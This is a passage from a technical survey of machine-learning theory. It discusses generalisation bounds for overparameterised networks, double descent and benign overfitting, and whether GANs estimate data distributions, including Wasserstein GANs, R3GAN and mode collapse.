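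With the constants Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the signal always contributes 4 towards the correct answer. On a training example, the stored copy of its own noise adds about 32, for a total near 36. A new example has no stored copy, so its noise contributes a random amount that averages zero. If D is 1,000 times m, that amount has a standard deviation of about 1, so the total is almost always positive and the classifier makes almost no mistakes on new data.

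If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the total becomes roughly 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the reversed data set is as typical a sample as the original. Uniform convergence lets us exclude a small fraction of unlucky samples, but we must exclude the same ones for every classifier that training might produce. Each classifier has its own bad sample, and together there are too many to exclude. Even the tightest uniform bound on these classifiers is therefore close to 1, although each has a true error close to 0.

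Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a slightly larger one. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, though its error on new points was low.

They also checked published bounds that replace the number of parameters with the size of the weights. When five-layer networks were trained one example at a time on m handwritten digits, the test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data thus divided the error by 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by at least 4.8. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

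Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that ordinary deep networks work like their examples, with a fit that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training points. Their result leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, and it doesn't rule out a good bound on a modified classifier. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves very few parameters and gives a useful bound, but for a different classifier from the one that training produced. Much of the progress since then has come from modifying networks in a similar way.

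### Wilson's soft preferences

Wilson responds to the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper by writing, "Understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't explain their results, but complains that they and many others overlooked older theory that can.

He starts from *inductive bias*, a learning method's preference for some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. A *soft* inductive bias disfavours some solutions without forbidding any. Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many powers of x and a penalty that rises with the power:

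loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ²

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on x but 1,024 on x¹⁰. When the points lie along a straight line, the model fits the line, because that is the exact fit with the smallest penalty. When the points are random, it uses the high powers despite their larger penalties and fits the noise. Wilson shows a polynomial of order 150 doing both. He also reproduces a version of the CIFAR-10 experiment in which only some labels are altered. For this he uses a Gaussian process, an established statistical method that involves no neural network.

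These examples show that models able to fit noise can still predict well, and that this isn't unique to neural networks. They explain less about where a network's preferences come from. Wilson used the penalty to give his polynomial a preference for low powers, but nobody wrote a comparable preference into Inception, which did well even with its penalties switched off.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

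Wilson's main theoretical tool is the *countable-hypothesis bound*, whose basic ideas he traces to the 1980s. It works for an infinite list of functions, provided that someone assigns each function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + Δ√((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n)

where R is the true error, R̂ is the training error and Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 for an error rate.

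The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For any one function fixed in advance, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²). We choose a separate t for each function h so that this limit equals P(h)δ. Adding up the limits, the probability that any function's true error exceeds its training error by more than its t is at most δ. Solving for t gives the square root in the bound, and functions with larger weights get a smaller t.

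A natural way to assign weights is by length of description. If a function takes b bits to write down in a code chosen beforehand, its weight is about 2^−b, and log 1/P(h) is b × 0.693. Take 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, and ignore the few extra bits needed to mark where a description ends. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, the gap is at most

√((6,931 + 3) / 100,000) ≈ 0.26

so if it makes no mistakes on the training data, its true error is at most 26%. A network stored as 1.6 million 32-bit numbers, about the size of Inception, takes 51.2 million bits, and the same formula gives a gap of about 19. That is vacuous. The bound drops below 1 only when the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, which means compressing the network to less than 1/350 of its stored size.

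Unlike the class-based bounds, this one can distinguish true labels from random ones. Writing down 50,000 random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and very few random labellings can be described in far fewer. A network that reproduces all the random labels must therefore take about as many bits, and at that size the bound on the gap is already 1.07. A network trained on true labels might compress much further. Zhang and colleagues wrote that no one had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple", and Wilson proposes compressed size as that measure.

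The code has to be fixed before training. If an engineer could choose it afterwards, she could give her own network the one-bit name "1" and claim a gap of 0.6%, but the theorem would no longer apply because the weights would depend on the data.

*PAC-Bayes bounds* extend the idea from a single network to a probability distribution Q over networks. They replace log 1/P(h) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how far training has moved the probabilities from those assigned beforehand. This divergence is smaller when many similar networks fit the data about equally well, because Q then doesn't have to single out one of them.

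### How tight are the bounds in practice?

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reported the first meaningful guarantee of this kind for networks of practical size. It guaranteed an error of at most 96.5% on ImageNet, compared with 99.9% for guessing, and the paper described its bounds as "far from tight".

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, improved on this considerably. Wilson is one of the co-authors. They started from random parameter values and let training adjust only a small number of combinations of them, not each parameter separately. They then rounded those few numbers to a handful of levels and stored them in an efficient code. One network for recognising handwritten digits came down to 0.38 kilobytes. These are the upper limits they proved on the error rate:

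| Data | Error from guessing | Weights fixed before seeing any data | Weights based on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Wilson cites the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 to show how tight such bounds can be. It is a valid guarantee, but weak evidence for his argument. To get it, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on one part of the data, assigned high weight to networks near that one, and computed the bound on the rest. They acknowledge that most of the learning happened in the first stage, which the bound doesn't cover. When the second stage changes almost nothing, they explain, the result is essentially a test on held-out data, which any practitioner can run without a theory of generalisation.

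The 58.2% bound is therefore the better measure of what the theory explains. It covers all of the learning from CIFAR-10, and it is far below the 90% error from guessing but far above the 14% test error of Zhang and colleagues' unregularised Inception. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet lowers the bound to 35.1%, but that bound does not account for what the network learned in the earlier training.

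The bounds changed with the data as they should. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, the bound on error was 100% at every level of compression they tried. But their method gave tighter bounds for smaller networks, whereas larger ones usually generalise better in practice. They list this among the work's limitations and say that they are only "scratching the surface of explaining generalization". Wilson, however, lists the work among those whose bounds tighten as models grow.

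The bounds had to be adapted further for language models, because a language model's loss has no upper limit (it can give the observed token a probability arbitrarily close to zero) and neighbouring tokens are not independent. Wilson reports that later work dealt with both problems and produced meaningful bounds for models with billions of parameters. Some of these bounds no longer require replacing the model with a compressed version trained in a restricted space. In 2025, according to Wilson, Marc Finzi and colleagues obtained bounds that also account for how performance improves with model size and data. This is strong evidence that the approach works beyond small image classifiers. The puzzle is a little different for language models, however, because many train on more tokens than they have parameters and couldn't store all their training data.

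A tight bound can still fail to track how well a network generalises. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) tested whether measures of generalisation change when the network's performance does. Changing only the optimiser moved one popular measure, based on the size of the weights, from around 100,000 to around 0.1, though the test error barely changed. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same values for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although these differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Louis report that the tightest compression bound, from Lotfi and colleagues, also fails their tests.

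They had more success with a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. This bound tracked both the difficulty of the data and the benefit of more examples. But it doesn't account for how training proceeds, so it leaves out feature learning, which Wilson himself considers largely what sets neural networks apart from other models.

### A second descent

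In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues separately challenged the U-shaped curve by plotting test error against the number of parameters for several kinds of model. As expected from the textbooks, the error fell, then rose to a peak near the point where the model could just fit every training example. But with still more parameters it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern *double descent*. In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found it in modern deep networks too, and showed that near the peak, extra training data could make a network perform worse. Wilson notes that physicists studying simple neural networks had seen similar curves by 1989.

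Linear regression is enough to show how the peak arises. Suppose there are n = 100 examples and p features, all drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and the outcome is a weighted sum of those features plus noise with variance σ². With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. *Minimum-norm regression* uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent starting from zero finds the same set.

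Fitting the noise in the training outcomes adds an expected squared error on new cases of

σ² × p/(n − p − 1) if p is less than n − 1

σ² × n/(p − n − 1) if p is greater than n + 1

There is also a bias term. With more features than examples, the data determine only n of the p directions in which the coefficients could point, and on average a share 1 − n/p of the signal's variance is lost. If the signal has four times the variance of the noise, the figures are:

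| Features | Error from fitting noise | Error from bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0σ² | 0 | 1.0σ² |
| 105 | 25σ² | 0.2σ² | 25.2σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 3.6σ² | 3.7σ² |

With 105 features, the model can only just fit all 100 points, so it needs large, erratic coefficients. With 1,000, it can spread the adjustment thinly over many features, so the noise does little harm. The formulas also show that more data can increase the error. With 105 features, doubling the number of examples from 50 to 100 raises the total error from about 3.0σ² to 25.2σ².

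The last row shows that a model can be on the second descent and still predict poorly. Always predicting the average outcome would give an error of 4σ², and the model with 1,000 features does barely better. It avoids the damage from noise mostly by shrinking everything, including the signal.

### Fitting noise harmlessly

For a perfect fit to be worth having, the features must be unequal. *Benign overfitting* is the name for a perfect fit to noisy data that still predicts well, and Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out in 2020 when it happens in minimum-norm regression. There should be a small number k of strong directions, in which the inputs vary a lot, and a very large number of weak ones. The model learns the signal from the strong directions and uses the weak ones to absorb the noise. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

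σ² × (k/n + n/R)

where R is roughly the number of weak directions if they are about equally weak. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, this comes to 0.01σ² + 0.01σ², so fitting the noise exactly costs very little. The signal must lie mainly in the strong directions, or the model will lose it as in the example with 1,000 equal features.

Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a later analysis by Bartlett and two co-authors in which the fitted function is the sum of a simple part, used for prediction, and a spiky part, which makes the fit exact. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier has the same structure. The noise it stores strongly affects its output at the training points and almost nowhere else.

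Benign overfitting also explains why it is so hard to find useful bounds on the gap between training and true error for these networks. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, in both the training data and any new data. A model that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error, but even the best possible classifier would disagree with 10% of new labels. The gap is therefore at least 10 percentage points however much training data there is, so no bound that shrinks to zero with more data can hold for such a model, even if its predictions are nearly optimal.

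### Counting effective parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) defend the old U-shaped curve in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. They re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that in each case the way of adding parameters changed at the peak in test error.

This is easiest to see for trees. Belkin and colleagues first gave a single tree more and more leaves. Once it could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging over more trees. Adding leaves eventually increased the error, as textbooks predict, but adding trees only reduced it. When Curth and colleagues switched from leaves to trees earlier, the peak in error moved and could even disappear. In the regression experiment, the change in how parameters are added is hidden. Past the threshold, minimum-norm regression is equivalent to ordinary regression on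 n combinations of the features, so additional features improve those combinations without increasing the number of fitted coefficients.

Curth and colleagues then replaced the parameter count with a measure of how a model uses its training data. Each method they studied predicts with a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The *effective number of parameters* is the number of training examples times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. With 10,000 training examples, a model that copies the outcome of the nearest one has a sum of squares of 1, and so 10,000 effective parameters. If it averages the nearest ten, each weight is 0.1, the sum is 0.1, and it has 1,000. Plotted against this measure, the double-descent curves become U-shaped.

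This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that trees or linear regression overturned the bias-variance trade-off. It is less useful for prediction, because the measure is closely tied to the quantity it should explain. When the weights don't depend on the noise, the sum of squared weights times σ² is exactly the variance of the prediction. In the regression example above, the three models have about 102, 2,500 and 11 effective parameters, which are the noise terms multiplied by 100/σ². Counting effective parameters also requires fitting the model, or at least knowing its inputs. Curth and colleagues explicitly left deep networks out of their study, and a deep network's predictions aren't a simple weighted sum of training outcomes.

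### Why does training find a compressible network?

The countable-hypothesis bound makes the claim that statistical theory explains generalisation more plausible than it would seem from the random-label experiment alone. The bound is established theory and gives a proved limit on error. Under it, a trained network will generalise if it has a short description, even if it has more parameters than examples. But checking for a short description requires training the network and then compressing it, so the bound applies to a network that already exists and doesn't explain why training produced a compressible one.

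As a partial answer, Wilson suggests that as a network grows, the settings that fit the data in a simple way take up a much larger share of all possible settings, so almost any search will land on one. He cites experiments in which researchers drew random parameter values until they found a good fit, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the usual way. Lotfi and colleagues got nearly the same CIFAR-10 limits whether they trained on random batches (74.7%) or on all the data at once (75.3%). The randomness of stochastic gradient descent therefore doesn't seem to be essential. Wilson says it is still "a fascinating open question" why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions, and theories of training dynamics are one attempt to answer it.

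Simple measures of the solution, such as its norm, have not explained why these networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues classified handwritten digits with a minimum-norm method, and the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they first preprocessed the images with a filter, the error fell to 0.6% but the norm rose to 390. A smaller norm therefore did not mean better predictions when the images were represented differently.

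Sterkenburg and colleagues think this difficulty is general. They argue that the classical theorems link generalisation to the simplicity of a class, and they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model. Whether one function is simpler than another depends on the language used to describe them. Compression bounds also rely on a small class, since fewer than 2^10,001 functions can have descriptions of up to 10,000 bits. In effect, the class is fixed in advance, and a network gets a better guarantee if it belongs to it. The bound would be just as valid for an equally small class of functions that looked complicated to us. It is an additional fact, partly about photographs, that a network which fits real photographs falls into the class of short descriptions.

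An experiment by Lotfi and colleagues supports this reading. They compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 parameters. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the convolutional network compressed better and had the better bound. They then rearranged the pixels of the images, which destroys the small patterns that a convolutional network detects but leaves the labels correct. The convolutional network became much harder to compress, and its bound became the worse of the two. The fully connected network, which does not rely on neighbouring pixels, was unaffected.

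## Is training a GAN a way of estimating a distribution?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces samples without their probabilities, so engineers can't train it by maximum likelihood in the usual way. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) still presented GANs as a way to learn the *distribution* of the data, meaning the probability (strictly, the probability density) of every possible picture. It also proved that the method succeeds under ideal conditions.

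### Two networks, trained in turn

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). A new z gives a new picture, so the generator has a distribution of its own, which depends on its parameters. The discriminator, D, takes a picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the picture came from the training data and not from the generator. One round of training goes like this:

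1. Draw a batch of random lists, turn them into pictures with the generator, and draw equally many real pictures.
2. Change the discriminator's parameters slightly, so that its output rises on the real pictures and falls on the generated ones.
3. Draw new random lists. Holding the discriminator fixed, work out how its output on the generated pictures depends on the generator's parameters, and change those parameters slightly to raise it.

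Goodfellow and colleagues allowed several discriminator updates per round but used one in their experiments. The generator never receives a real picture, so all its information about the data comes through the discriminator.

One formula covers both networks:

V = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated pictures

Training the discriminator raises V and training the generator lowers it, which makes this a *minimax* game. If D outputs 0.9 on every real picture and 0.2 on every generated one, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If D outputs 0.5 on every picture, V is −1.39.

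Training the discriminator is standard statistics. If we label real pictures 1 and generated ones 0, raising V is the same as raising the likelihood of the labels, as in Efron's regression on newborn babies.

Practitioners usually train the generator with a different loss from the one in the formula. Early in training, the generator's pictures are so bad that D might output 0.001 on them. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score (before an S-shaped curve converts it to a probability) is then only −0.001, so the generator hardly changes. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested raising log D(G(z)) instead, which has a slope of 0.999 at the same point. This *non-saturating* loss has the same solution but gives a much stronger signal. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the minimax version as mostly of interest because it is easy to analyse.

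### What the best discriminator computes

Let p(x) be the probability of a picture x in the data and q(x) its probability under the generator. Then

V = Σ [ p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) ]

and we can choose the best D(x) for each picture separately. The slope of p log D + q log(1 − D) is p/D − q/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives

best D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

To see what the generator then minimises, put this back into V. Write m for the average of the two distributions, (p + q)/2, so that the best D is p/2m and 1 − D is q/2m:

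V = Σ p log(p/2m) + Σ q log(q/2m) = −log 4 + KL(p, m) + KL(q, m)

Here KL(p, m) = Σ p log(p/m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average of the two KL terms is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, JS(p, q), so V = −log 4 + 2 JS(p, q). JS(p, q) is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The generator therefore does best against a perfect discriminator by matching the data distribution exactly, which makes D equal to 0.5 everywhere.

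Suppose only two pictures are possible, A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Data, p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generator, q | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Best discriminator, p/(p + q) | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Average, m | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The generator makes A too often, so an A is more likely to be generated than real. KL(p, m) is 0.087 and KL(q, m) is 0.116, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is their average, is about 0.10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the generator shifts its probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to 0.02.

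### Why GANs seem to escape statistics

The missing likelihood is the most obvious reason. Calculating the probability of a given face would require finding every z that produces it and adding up their probabilities. A standard formula does this when the generator is reversible and has as many inputs as outputs, but a typical generator turns a hundred or so random numbers into thousands of pixel values. To compare their model with others, Goodfellow and colleagues had to approximate the likelihood by placing a small bell curve around each generated sample, a method they admitted works poorly in high dimensions.

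A GAN generator's loss is also unusual because it depends on the discriminator, which changes every round, whereas the formula for squared error in a regression stays the same throughout training. A falling generator loss could therefore mean better pictures or a worse discriminator.

Finally, the solution is an equilibrium of a game, not the lowest point of a fixed function. In the example with two pictures, if the discriminator outputs 0.36 on A and 0.83 on B, the generator's best response is to make only B. The best discriminator would then output 1 on A and 0.33 on B, and the generator's best response would be to make only A. If each network always gave its best response, the generator would alternate between A and B forever and never reach the even split. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof of convergence avoids this by assuming that the generator's distribution changes in small steps and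 that the discriminator is optimal at each step. It also assumes that training can adjust the distribution directly, whereas real training adjusts a network's parameters.

### A classifier as a two-sample test

Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, argue that statisticians already had a category for such methods. In 1984, Peter Diggle and Richard Gratton distinguished *prescribed* models, which give a formula for the probability of the data, from *implicit* models, which only give a procedure for producing data. A simulated epidemic is an implicit model. It is easy to simulate people meeting and infecting each other at random, but usually infeasible to write down the probability of the case counts that a health ministry recorded. Researchers in ecology, population genetics and climate science have long fitted such simulators by comparing their output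 with real observations. In *approximate Bayesian computation*, for example, they try many parameter values and keep those whose simulated data are close enough to the real data.

Comparing two sets of data to decide whether they come from the same distribution is what statisticians call a *two-sample test*. A classifier can carry one out. If it can't separate the sets better than chance on new examples, they give no sign of a difference. If it can, its output also estimates where they differ. Rearranging the formula for the best discriminator gives

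p(x)/q(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x))

In the example, 0.36/0.64 is about 0.56, which matches 0.5/0.9. For B, 0.83/0.17 is about 5, which matches 0.5/0.1, so the generator makes B one-fifth as often as it should. The discriminator therefore estimates a *density ratio* without needing a formula for p or q. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan cite earlier uses of this trick in medical case-control studies and particle physics.

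The GAN began as an argument about how to compare two samples. In *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), Goodfellow recalls that fellow students wanted to check whether generated images had the right average brightness, then the right correlations between pairs of pixels, then the right products of triplets. This is an old statistical method called moment matching. An image of 1,000 pixels has about 166 million triplets, so Goodfellow suggested a new approach, in which a second network would learn which features were worth checking, perhaps a thousand of them.

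The Jensen–Shannon divergence isn't essential either. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, showed that the same kind of training works for any *f-divergence*, a family of the form

Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL(p, q), which maximum likelihood minimises when data are plentiful. A GAN can therefore approximate maximum likelihood without ever computing a likelihood. Nowozin and colleagues tested this by fitting a single bell curve to data from a mixture of several, which no single curve can match. They also computed the best answer directly:

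| Divergence | Mean of the best-fitting curve | Mean found by adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p, q) | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| KL(q, p) | 1.58 | 1.56 |
| Pearson chi-squared | 0.57 | 0.62 |

In this small problem, adversarial training is clearly an estimation method, since it comes close to a known target each time. The choice of target matters because the model is wrong. If the generator in the earlier example stopped making B, KL(p, q) would be infinite, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be only 0.22. GAN training therefore puts only a limited penalty on leaving out half of the data.

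Economists have used adversarial training to estimate quantities they care about, which makes it statistics even in the narrow sense. In *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020) replaced the generator network with an economic model of how elderly people save, and adjusted its parameters until a discriminator could no longer tell simulated people from real ones. They proved that if the model is correct and the discriminator is rich enough, no standard method gives more precise estimates in large samples. Their results suggest that elderly people at all levels of wealth, not only the rich, save to leave money to their heirs.

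For GANs with ordinary neural networks, Belomestny, Moulines and colleagues (2021), in *Rates of convergence for density estimation with generative adversarial networks*, proved a guarantee of the kind statisticians give for other density estimators. With n examples in d dimensions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the truth shrinks at least as fast as

(log n / n)^(2β/(2β + d))

where β measures how smooth the true density is. They also proved that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithm. In two dimensions with β = 2, halving the error takes roughly three times as much data. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, and there the formula asks for an increase by a factor with more than 230 digits.

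GANs produce recognisable pictures from far less data than that, so the theorem shows that a GAN is a respectable estimator but doesn't explain its success with images. *Rates of convergence for nonparametric estimation of singular distributions* (2022) argues similarly that this line of work can't explain why deep generative models beat classical methods, because it only shows that their rate is the best possible in the worst case. The guarantee also assumes that training solves the minimax problem exactly. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) makes the same assumption. It attributes two parts of a GAN's error to the limits of its networks and two to the limited number of real and random samples, but none to training that stops short of the solution.

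### Distributions that do not overlap

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) identifies a more basic problem with the Jensen–Shannon account. A generator with 100 random inputs can vary its pictures in at most 100 independent ways, even though each picture may have thousands of pixel values. Its pictures therefore lie on something like a thin sheet in the space of all possible pictures. Real photographs probably lie on a thin sheet too, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static.

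Two such sheets will almost never coincide over any sizeable area, just as two curves usually cross only at isolated points, if they meet at all. A perfect discriminator then exists, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence takes its maximum value, log 2 (about 0.69), however close the sheets are. The perfect discriminator is also flat around nearly every picture, so its slope gives the generator no direction to move in. Arjovsky and Bottou checked this by training a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then freezing the generator and training a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated pictures already looked good.

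Maximum likelihood doesn't work any better here, because KL(p, q) is infinite when the sheets don't overlap. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the model's output so that it covers the whole space. According to *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), the best amount of noise for one image model was about 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. That much noise spoils the pictures, so researchers leave it out when they display samples, even though the likelihoods they report depend on it.

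Arjovsky and colleagues proposed measuring the *Wasserstein distance* instead. Think of each distribution as a pile of earth. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth times how far it travels. Their main example has real data spread evenly along a vertical line, while the generator produces points on a parallel line at a distance θ:

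| θ | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | KL(p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 | infinite |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.69 | infinite |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the Wasserstein distance shrinks as the lines get closer, so only its slope tells the generator to reduce θ.

Finding the cheapest way to move the earth is impractical for images, but a theorem by Leonid Kantorovich and Gennady Rubinstein turns the problem into one that a network can approximate:

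W(p, q) = maximum over f of [ average of f on real data − average of f on generated data ]

The function f can take any value, but its slope cannot exceed 1 anywhere. For the parallel lines with the generator on the right, f can be minus the horizontal position, and the difference is θ. In a Wasserstein GAN, a network called the *critic* replaces the discriminator and learns f. To limit its slope, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, a method they called "clearly terrible". *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced this with a *gradient penalty*, which pushes the critic's slope towards 1 at points between real and generated examples.

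### Is the GAN really minimising a distance?

Wasserstein GANs trained more stably, and in experiments on bedroom photographs the critic's loss fell as the pictures improved. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) gives reason to doubt that the better distance was responsible. In its experiments, an ordinary non-saturating GAN brought the lines together in the parallel-lines example, even though the Jensen–Shannon divergence provides no useful slope there. Gradient penalties also helped ordinary GANs, where the Wasserstein argument gives no reason to expect a benefit. The ordinary GAN did have trouble in higher dimensions, where versions with a penalty fitted the data better.

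They explain that a divergence describes where the game should end, not how training gets there. The non-saturating loss can magnify tiny differences in the discriminator's output, so the generator may receive a useful signal where the theory of the minimax loss predicts none. Goodfellow, Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, who gave GANs their statistical interpretation, were among the co-authors who helped to show its limits.

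Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) found, in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, that a critic trained on small batches doesn't measure the true distance accurately, and that a method that measured the distance between batches better produced worse pictures. They also found that a set of blurry averages, each at the centre of a cluster of photographs, had a lower Wasserstein distance to the data than batches of real photographs did, because the distance compares images pixel by pixel. A generator that minimised this batch distance would therefore make blurry pictures. They credit the success of Wasserstein GANs to the limit on the critic's slope, and cite a large comparison in which ordinary GANs did about as well with carefully chosen settings.

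This is a problem for the claim that statistical theory explains why GANs work. The method used the distance that the theory recommended minimising, and it worked, but apparently for another reason. The claim that training a GAN estimates a distribution is easier to defend, because a procedure can do that without reducing any particular distance at every step, much as different algorithms can reach the same regression line. Experiments are needed to show how close real GANs come to the distribution of their data, particularly because training can fail to converge or can produce a model whose outputs vary too little.

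### GANs after diffusion models

GANs dominated image generation for about five years, but *diffusion models* have largely replaced them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and makes a new one by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. It needs no second network to train against. Goodfellow told Bauman that the difficulty of training one network inside the training loop of another is "a lot of why GANs are not the state of the art". *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) says that GANs have often gained less from scaling up than diffusion models have.

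GANs are still fast, because a generator makes a picture in a single pass. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, examined how much of GANs' poor reputation came from outdated designs. Their model, R3GAN, trains the discriminator on the difference between its scores for a real picture and a generated one, and penalises steep changes in the score around either picture. They proved that training with this loss converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

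Huang and colleagues then stripped a popular GAN, StyleGAN2, of its many special tricks and rebuilt it as R3GAN. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features that an image classifier computes from real and generated pictures, with lower scores being better. On photographs of faces, removing the tricks worsened the FID from 7.5 to 12.5. The new loss lowered it only to 11.7, and modern network layers then lowered it to 7.0. The better-founded loss thus improved the score much less than the network design did, although Huang and colleagues say that the loss's stability made the redesign possible. With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN reached 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On small ImageNet pictures, it scored 2.09 with one pass through the network, slightly better than the 2.23 of a strong diffusion model that needed 79 passes.

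Huang and colleagues had not tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) applied a version of its loss to larger pictures, using transformers for both networks. Training failed when they simply enlarged the networks, but worked once they also lowered the learning rate in proportion to the networks' width and gave the generator's early layers direct feedback. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.18 with one pass per picture. The best diffusion models in their comparison scored between 1.35 and 1.42, but ran their networks 500 times per picture.

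Adversarial training is also still used as a finishing step for diffusion models. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) turns a slow video model into one that needs a single step. Adversarial training alone made the model collapse, so the researchers first trained it to imitate the slow model in one step. This gave very blurry results, which they then improved using a discriminator. *SeedVR2* (2025) applies the same approach to restoring low-quality video, and *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several later versions, including one for real-time streaming. In medicine, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate pictures of developing embryos, for which real examples are scarce.

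Statisticians and economists have also adopted GANs. *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) uses them to create realistic artificial data for testing other statistical methods, and *Extended Wasserstein-GAN Approach to Causal Distribution Learning* (2026) uses them to estimate causal distributions without estimating a density. *Two-way Guidance* (2026) uses them to fit simulators. Its generator produces plausible values for the simulator's parameters from data, and a critic compares these with the values that actually produced the data. The method has statistical guarantees if the errors from imperfect training and from the critic's limited flexibility are small enough.

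## Do image generators learn the distribution they are trained on?

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a GAN's generator should match the data distribution, but their proof assumes an unlimited supply of real pictures and a discriminator that can compute any function. A real discriminator has a fixed number of parameters and learns from a finite number of pictures, so it may fail to detect what is missing from the generator's output. In the worst cases, the generator produces far less variety than its training data contain, a failure called *mode collapse*.

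### What a limited discriminator can miss

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved that the usual training objective can't rule out mode collapse. Suppose a generator stores m randomly chosen real pictures and outputs one of them each time. A discriminator can catch it only by giving those m pictures a different average score from real pictures in general. For one discriminator, fixed in advance, with scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two averages differ by more than ε to at most 2exp(−2mε²).

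There are infinitely many possible discriminators, but two with nearly the same parameters give nearly the same scores, so it is enough to check a finite grid of them. With p parameters, the logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly p times a slowly growing factor. Adding up the probabilities over the grid, the stored pictures fool every discriminator at once when

m ≈ p/ε², times a constant and a logarithmic factor

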